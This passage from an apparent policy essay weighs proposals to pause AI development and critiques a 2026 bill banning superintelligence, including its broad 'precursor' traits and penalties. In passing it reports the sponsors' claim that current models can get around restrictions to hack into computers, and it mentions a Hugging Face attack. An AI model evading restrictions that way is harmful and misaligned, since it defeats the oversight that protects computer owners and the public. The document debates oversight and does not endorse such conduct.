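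Supporters also disagree about when a pause should end. In 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders and scientists asked for a pause of at least six months, but a pause of that length can end without having made anyone safer. Christiano's condition is the right goal, but people would disagree about whether developers had met it, as they do about Anthropic's threshold. If a pause lasts until a regulator is operating, everyone can tell when it should end, but the regulator can start work before it knows how to make AI safe.

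Justifying a pause takes stronger evidence than justifying incident reports, because a needless pause would do so much harm. Companies could easily provide part of that evidence. In his commentary on METR's assessment, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read what METR read without revealing it to competitors, and would lose almost nothing if the evidence proved reassuring.

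### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets out penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution, or a "corporate death penalty", for companies. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

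The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. Its definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The AI Futures Project reserves the term for systems that are much better than the best people at virtually everything. Chen and colleagues concluded in February that language models already had general intelligence. By their standard, the first part of the bill's definition arguably describes products that a billion people use.

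Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that a second clause of the bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but the sponsors announced that today's models can automate research. They also said that these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait, so by their account the bill would outlaw existing systems.

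Supporters can reply that this is the purpose. If automated research leads to superintelligence, a ban that covers only superintelligence itself comes too late, and the Hugging Face attack shows that one of the traits is already dangerous. This position is coherent, but it changes what they have to prove. People lose very little from a ban on a system that nobody has built if that system is far away, but they would lose a great deal from the first day of a ban on coding agents, whatever the timeline. Supporters therefore need to show that those agents are dangerous enough to give up. Saying that the agents "could lead to" superintelligence establishes only a possibility, and the same could be said of a faster chip or a good mathematics course.

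The penalties make the vagueness worse. *Reason* objects that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and a researcher who has downloaded a capable model and read a few forecasts might have trouble denying that they knew of the risk.

The bill has not passed, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. That would match the November forecasts better, but its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the present bill mentions only once and does not define. They could define it by the pace of research, but that definition would have all the difficulties of Anthropic's threshold. Or they could forbid a company to let an AI system start training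 its successor without a named person's approval. Inspectors could check that rule from the company's records, but it would permit nearly all of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, where AI was mostly helping people who were still in charge.
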